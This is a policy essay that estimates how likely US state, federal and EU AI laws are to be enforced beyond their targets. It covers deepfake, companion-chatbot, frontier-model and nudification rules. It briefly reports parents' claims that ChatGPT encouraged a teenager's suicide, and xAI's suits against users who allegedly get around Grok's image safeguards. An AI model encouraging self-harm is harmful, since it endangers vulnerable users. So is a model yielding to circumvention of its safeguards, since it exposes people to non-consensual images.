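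In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement, labeled as a parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator who had voted for the state's 2023 law on election deepfakes, shared Elon Musk's repost of the video, which left out the label. She and Kohls then sued to challenge the law.

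The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) held that the statute does not cover parody that nobody could reasonably take as fact, so Kohls did not risk prosecution for his video. Franson's repost of the same video was arguably a crime. The order still denied her an injunction because she had not shown irreparable harm, and an appeals court upheld that result in February 2026, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026).

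Musk's company X has also sued over Minnesota's deepfake law. Weld (2025), in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, reported that X had not shown the law could harm it. The state has since argued that X faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. That gives X some reassurance, but a candidate can seek a court order without asking the attorney general.

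California's two election deepfake laws fared worse. AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. Federal judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). AB 2839 applied to people who, with malice, posted media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" and was likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such a post could sue for damages.

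Mendez struck that law down as well in *Kohls v. Bonta* (E.D. Cal. 2025). He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate and allowed fakes that flattered one, so it discriminated by viewpoint. It also exempted satire only if the satirist added a disclaimer in a set format, which Mendez thought would "kill the joke" (Bloomberg Law, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'*, 2025). Minnesota doesn't require such a label, though one is useful evidence that a fake is a joke.

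According to Kohls's lawyers, the state appealed in September 2025 and briefs were filed in early 2026 (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024). There appears to be no ruling yet. In January 2026, another judge struck down Hawaii's election-deepfake law on similar grounds (The Washington Times, 2026).

Montana has the clearest example of one of these laws being used against alleged satire. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) reports that the state bans AI content meant to deceive voters in the 60 days before an election. A political committee run by former legislator Dan Bartel sent flyers with photographs of candidates altered to include pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three of the candidates complained, and the state's election regulator opened an inquiry in April 2026.

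Montana's election regulator decided in August that the flyers were satire and promised to dismiss the complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). By then the June primary was over. In September a judge blocked the law only for Bartel and the committee, so it still applies to everyone else in Montana, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

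It is debatable whether this was off-target. People who follow state politics may have found the exaggeration obvious, but a voter who glanced at a realistic photograph could have believed it, and the law was meant to prevent something close to that.

For Minnesota, the event being forecast is a charge, lawsuit or formal complaint over something its maker presented as satire, including reposts. The Minnesota, Montana and Hawaii laws have each been through at least one election, and only Montana's seems to have led to such a complaint. Applying Laplace's rule of succession to one case in three gives 40%. That is probably too high, because all three laws attracted lawsuits and more than two dozen states have passed similar ones. Minnesota's law has also been through the 2024 and 2026 elections without a known case, and a judge has now interpreted it to exclude parody. A probability of 10–25%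 seems reasonable for Minnesota. For California's AB 2839, the probability is under 5%, since somebody would first have to revive the law.

### Companion chatbots

New York and California passed the first companion-chatbot laws in 2025, and they defined the product differently. New York's law covers systems "designed to simulate" a lasting human relationship. California's SB 243 covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like replies and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. It is much easier for a company to check what it designed a chatbot to do than to be sure what the chatbot can't do.

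General assistants probably fall within California's definition. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that a system doesn't have to be built for companionship if it can remember earlier conversations and meet social needs when a user asks. Covering general assistants is consistent with the law's intended target. Adam's Law is the popular name of SB 1119, California's second chatbot law, and presumably refers to Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old whose parents say ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, so a definition that left out ChatGPT would miss the case legislators had in mind.

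Games are exempt only if the character talks only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. A scripted shopkeeper easily qualifies, but an AI-driven character who can talk about grieving for a brother may not.

SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, reads the exemption as also covering technical support and business operations. While SB 243 was still a bill, another firm, Crowell & Moring, worried in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it could reach business assistants with an "ancillary social" use and "study buddy" bots that encourage students. The final exemption addresses much of the concern about business assistants, but it doesn't mention study bots. SB 1119 later exempted colleges that offer a chatbot purely for education, but that exemption doesn't cover a tutoring app for schoolchildren.

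Since January 2026, SB 243 has required operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. According to a California State Assembly analysis, anyone injured by a violation can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. They don't have to prove what the operator intended.

SB 243 appears to have produced no reported suits so far. Faegre Drinker's *Potential challenges to state AI laws* (2025) describes lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, at least three over minors and then seven against OpenAI, that relied on traditional liability law. This makes sense because a wrongful-death claim is worth far more than the $1,000 in fixed damages under SB 243. Fixed damages matter more to lawyers with thousands of mildly affected clients. National Law Review already links SB 243 to the wiretap law behind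 many suits over website chat windows.

Three other fixed-damages laws give a starting estimate of how likely SB 243 is to be applied beyond its intended targets. Lawyers used the video privacy act against ordinary shops and California's wiretap law against plumbers, while suits under Illinois's biometric law mostly hit its intended targets. Two of the three laws were therefore stretched, which gives 60% under Laplace's rule of succession. That figure is too high for SB 243, because the sample is made up of famous statutes and SB 243 requires an actual injury. A range of 25–45% seems fair for the chance of at least one suit against a study, game or business bot not sold as a companion.

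SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to its sponsor's California State Senate press release, and most of it applies from July 2027. Operators must determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child, with conversational memory off by default. Operators that admit children need risk assessments and independent audits. Under a late version of the bill, public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per negligent violation and $15,000 per intentional one, a California Legislature analysis shows. A child or parent can also sue over harm, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

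Adults who dislike face scans will lose some features, but legislators foresaw and openly accepted that result. The effect on teenagers is more troubling. An operator that excludes everyone under 18 avoids nearly all the new duties and only has to check ages, which for a small tutoring app is much cheaper than an audit. Character.AI has already removed chat for minors, and Australia's codes led some services to leave altogether. If a forecaster listed ten study and general assistants on January 1, 2027, there would be perhaps a 60–80% chance that at least one would close to Californian teenagers and blame the law.

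Colorado goes further than California and requires age estimation for any public conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong. In Congress, the GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors but define companions by what they are designed to encourage, much as New York does. Narrow definitions also deserve suspicion, because technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted, as McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*.

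### Frontier developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act target a handful of companies. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. In California, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety plans.

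Only the attorney general can sue under the California and New York laws. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's law, which applies from January 2027, allows up to $3 million for repeat offenders. Neither law requires proof of intent or lets officials stop a model. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but that clause was removed in negotiations with the governor.

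The most likely misuse is the one Chilson imagined for SB 1047, in which an official searches a company's safety documents for a broken promise to use as leverage in an unrelated dispute. An attorney general who dislikes a chatbot's politics might try it. But Missouri's inquiry into chatbot answers needed only a general consumer-protection law, so these statutes add little to what a hostile official can already do. The defendants can also afford to contest such cases. A forecast of 5–15% for this kind of misuse is therefore high enough.

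Definitions can still affect how broadly a statute applies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with an early federal draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft omitted the phrase "single incident" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so many small harms might have added up to one catastrophe. It also let an event count as a safety incident even if nobody had been hurt. That would help engineers learn from near misses, but a hostile official could also exploit it.

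### The power to block a model

The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the government could suspend a model's development or deployment. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the AI policy newsletter Transformer compared Trahan's revised version with two other proposals. All three, none of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models tested and let the government block dangerous ones.

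The three proposals differ in when the government acts. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding safety standards.

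Supporters want discretion because they don't think anyone can write the right rule in advance. "The technology is hard to measure," Andrew Freedman of the group Fathom said in a statement supporting FRONTIER, carried by Capitol Releases. Freedman wants independent verifiers whom the government can hold to account. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, links the change of mood in Washington to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April. A published safety plan cannot stop a company from releasing a model like that, and a lawsuit would come too late for anyone already hacked, so if the danger is real, somebody needs the power to block the release.

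The same power could be very useful to an official with another aim. Suppose a new model would earn $400 million a month and a court needs three months to review a block on its release. Even if the company won, it would lose $1.2 billion in sales. Agreeing to change how its chatbot answers questions about the president would cost almost nothing, and no judge would see the bargain. An official could also delay one company's model while letting a friendlier rival release its own.

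The government has already used an older power beyond its intended target. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Congress had meant that label for suppliers that a foreign adversary might sabotage. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the designation in March as probable retaliation, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a second designation under another statute. Anthropic could sue partly because the government had announced what it was doing and why.

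A rule like MONITOR's is harder to police than a power to suspend, because an official can block a release by doing nothing. To suspend a model, the government must act and defend its decision. The obvious fix is a deadline, after which the company may release the model unless the regulator has published written reasons for refusing. Supporters of approval can reasonably reply that an understaffed agency would miss deadlines, and a dangerous model could be released as a result. Allowing a short extension with a judge's consent would solve most of that problem.

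American law already provides some limits. Federal courts can set aside arbitrary agency decisions, and a company could argue that a block punished its speech. In Britain, ministers confirmed section 44 search orders for years before one decided to stop, which suggests that requiring a second signature helps only when the person signing is willing to refuse.

If Congress gives officials a power to block models, there is perhaps a 15–30% chance that within three years a court finds, or documents show, that they used it or threatened to use it for reasons unrelated to safety. The range is wide because no close reference class exists. Drug approval is a poor match because drugs, unlike models, don't generate statements about presidents that they might want to suppress.

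Preemption, federal law's power to override state law, is a separate issue. Bullock thought the early federal draft was the best framework available, but that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state AI laws. Transformer reports that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so developers would face federal discretion on top of California's and New York's rules.

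### Europe's nudification ban

The European Union targets the same apps as Minnesota but defines them differently. Its ban, a new entry in the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, has applied since December 2, 2026, and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to the European Parliament's May summary of the deal, which predates the final text, the ban covers systems that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexual activity, without consent. Companies may not sell a tool made for that purpose, or any other AI system that lacks reasonable safety measures against it. Using a system that way is also forbidden.

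This wording makes two of Minnesota's difficult cases easy, because the customer in a virtual fitting room and the cancer patient who wants to see a reconstruction have both consented to the picture. The bare-chested politician is still a problem, because he did not consent and someone must decide whether a man's chest is an intimate part.

The safety-measures test also changes what a company can argue in its defence. MPR News reported that xAI told the appeals court Grok has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, and that the company has begun suing users who allegedly get around them. xAI could reasonably cite these measures in its defence in Europe, but by its reading, Minnesota's ban applies regardless of such measures.

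The consent test has the weakness that Minnesota avoided, since an abuser can tick a box. A company with bad filters and good lawyers could also escape liability by arguing that its safety measures were "reasonable." A ban on the result is much easier to enforce.

National authorities enforce the AI Act, and breaking one of its prohibitions can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines that large will lead some companies to refuse lawful edits. There is perhaps a 40–65% chance that a large image service refuses fitting-room or medical edits for consenting Europeans and cites the ban as the reason. If Minnesota's ban survives the appeal, the chance of the same refusals there is probably about 65–85%, since xAI had already tightened Grok for the whole state. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota would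 have an easier time in court than California did, because intimate images are further from protected political speech.

### The laws side by side

The table also includes the Take It Down Act's removal duty. Most companies in the Dutch and Indian tests removed too much, so the event to forecast is that most test requests to remove lawful pictures would succeed if someone ran the test.

| Law | What triggers it | Enforcer and maximum | Mental state and safeguards | Likeliest off-target use by the end of 2028 | Author's estimate |
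|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota election-deepfake law | Realistic fake, near an election, meant to hurt a candidate or sway the result | Prosecutors: five years. Candidates: court orders | Knowledge or recklessness; parody falls outside | Formal action over satire, especially unlabelled reposts | 10–25% |
| California AB 2839 | Realistic fake likely to harm a candidate or trust in the result | Any recipient: damages | Malice; satire needs a label; struck down | The same, if an appeal revives it | Under 5% |
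| California SB 243 and SB 1119 | Chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Users: $1,000 or actual losses. Prosecutors: $15,000 | No intent needed; exemptions for service bots and some games | Suit against a study, game or business bot | 25–45% |
| | | | | Study or general assistant closes to teenagers | 60–80% |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Attorney general: $1 million, or $3 million for repeats in New York | No intent needed; high harm threshold, no power to block | Paperwork breach used as leverage in another dispute | 5–15% |
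| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Advanced model the government considers dangerous | New Commerce Department regulator: blocks the model | Court review; other limits depend on the final text | Block or threat for reasons unrelated to safety | 15–30% within three years, if one passes |
| EU nudification ban | Intimate image of an identifiable person without consent | National authorities: €35 million or 7% of turnover | Reasonable safety measures | Refusal of consensual edits | 40–65% |
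| Minnesota HF 1606 | Realistic intimate part missing from the original | Attorney general: $500,000. Victims can sue | No consent or medical exception; on hold | The same refusals, if the ban returns | 65–85% |
| Take It Down Act removal duty | Signed request from the person shown | FTC: $53,088 per violation | Good-faith safe harbour; no counter-notice | Platforms grant most test requests against lawful pictures | 55–80% |

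Nearly all the high estimates are for companies refusing, deleting or closing something, which is easy for them. The low estimates are for outcomes that require an official or plaintiff to at least start a case, and sometimes to win it.

### Redrafting the chatbot definition

California's phrase "capable of meeting a user's social needs" is the weakest wording in force because companies cannot easily tell whether it covers them. The obvious fix, covering only chatbots whose primary purpose is companionship, would please the makers of general assistants but exclude ChatGPT, the product Adam Raine used.

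A better version would look at what the company intended and at how many people use the product that way:

> "Companion chatbot" means a chatbot that gives human-like replies and that (a) its operator designs or markets for friendship, romance or emotional support, or (b) at least 10,000 people in California used during the previous year for repeated conversations about their personal lives, by the operator's reasonable estimate.

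The second branch sets its threshold at 10,000 people rather than at a share of users. If only 1% of a large assistant's ten million Californian users confide in it, that is still 100,000 people, whom a percentage-based rule would miss. A plumbing company's booking bot would never come close to the threshold.

The midpoint of the estimated range for the probability of suits against study, game and business bots was 35%, or odds of 7 to 13. Most of those defendants would now fall outside the statute's text, and a judge could dismiss the case early. Plaintiffs are good at finding other legal theories, so it would be rash to cut the odds by more than two-thirds. A two-thirds cut gives odds of 7 to 39, or about 15%. The risk that services will bar teenagers should also fall, mostly for small tutoring apps that would no longer face an audit.

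The new wording has two drawbacks. Operators would have to sample private conversations to estimate how many people confide in their chatbot. And a child harmed while using a study bot that only 3,000 people confide in could not sue under this statute and would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, as the families suing OpenAI already do.
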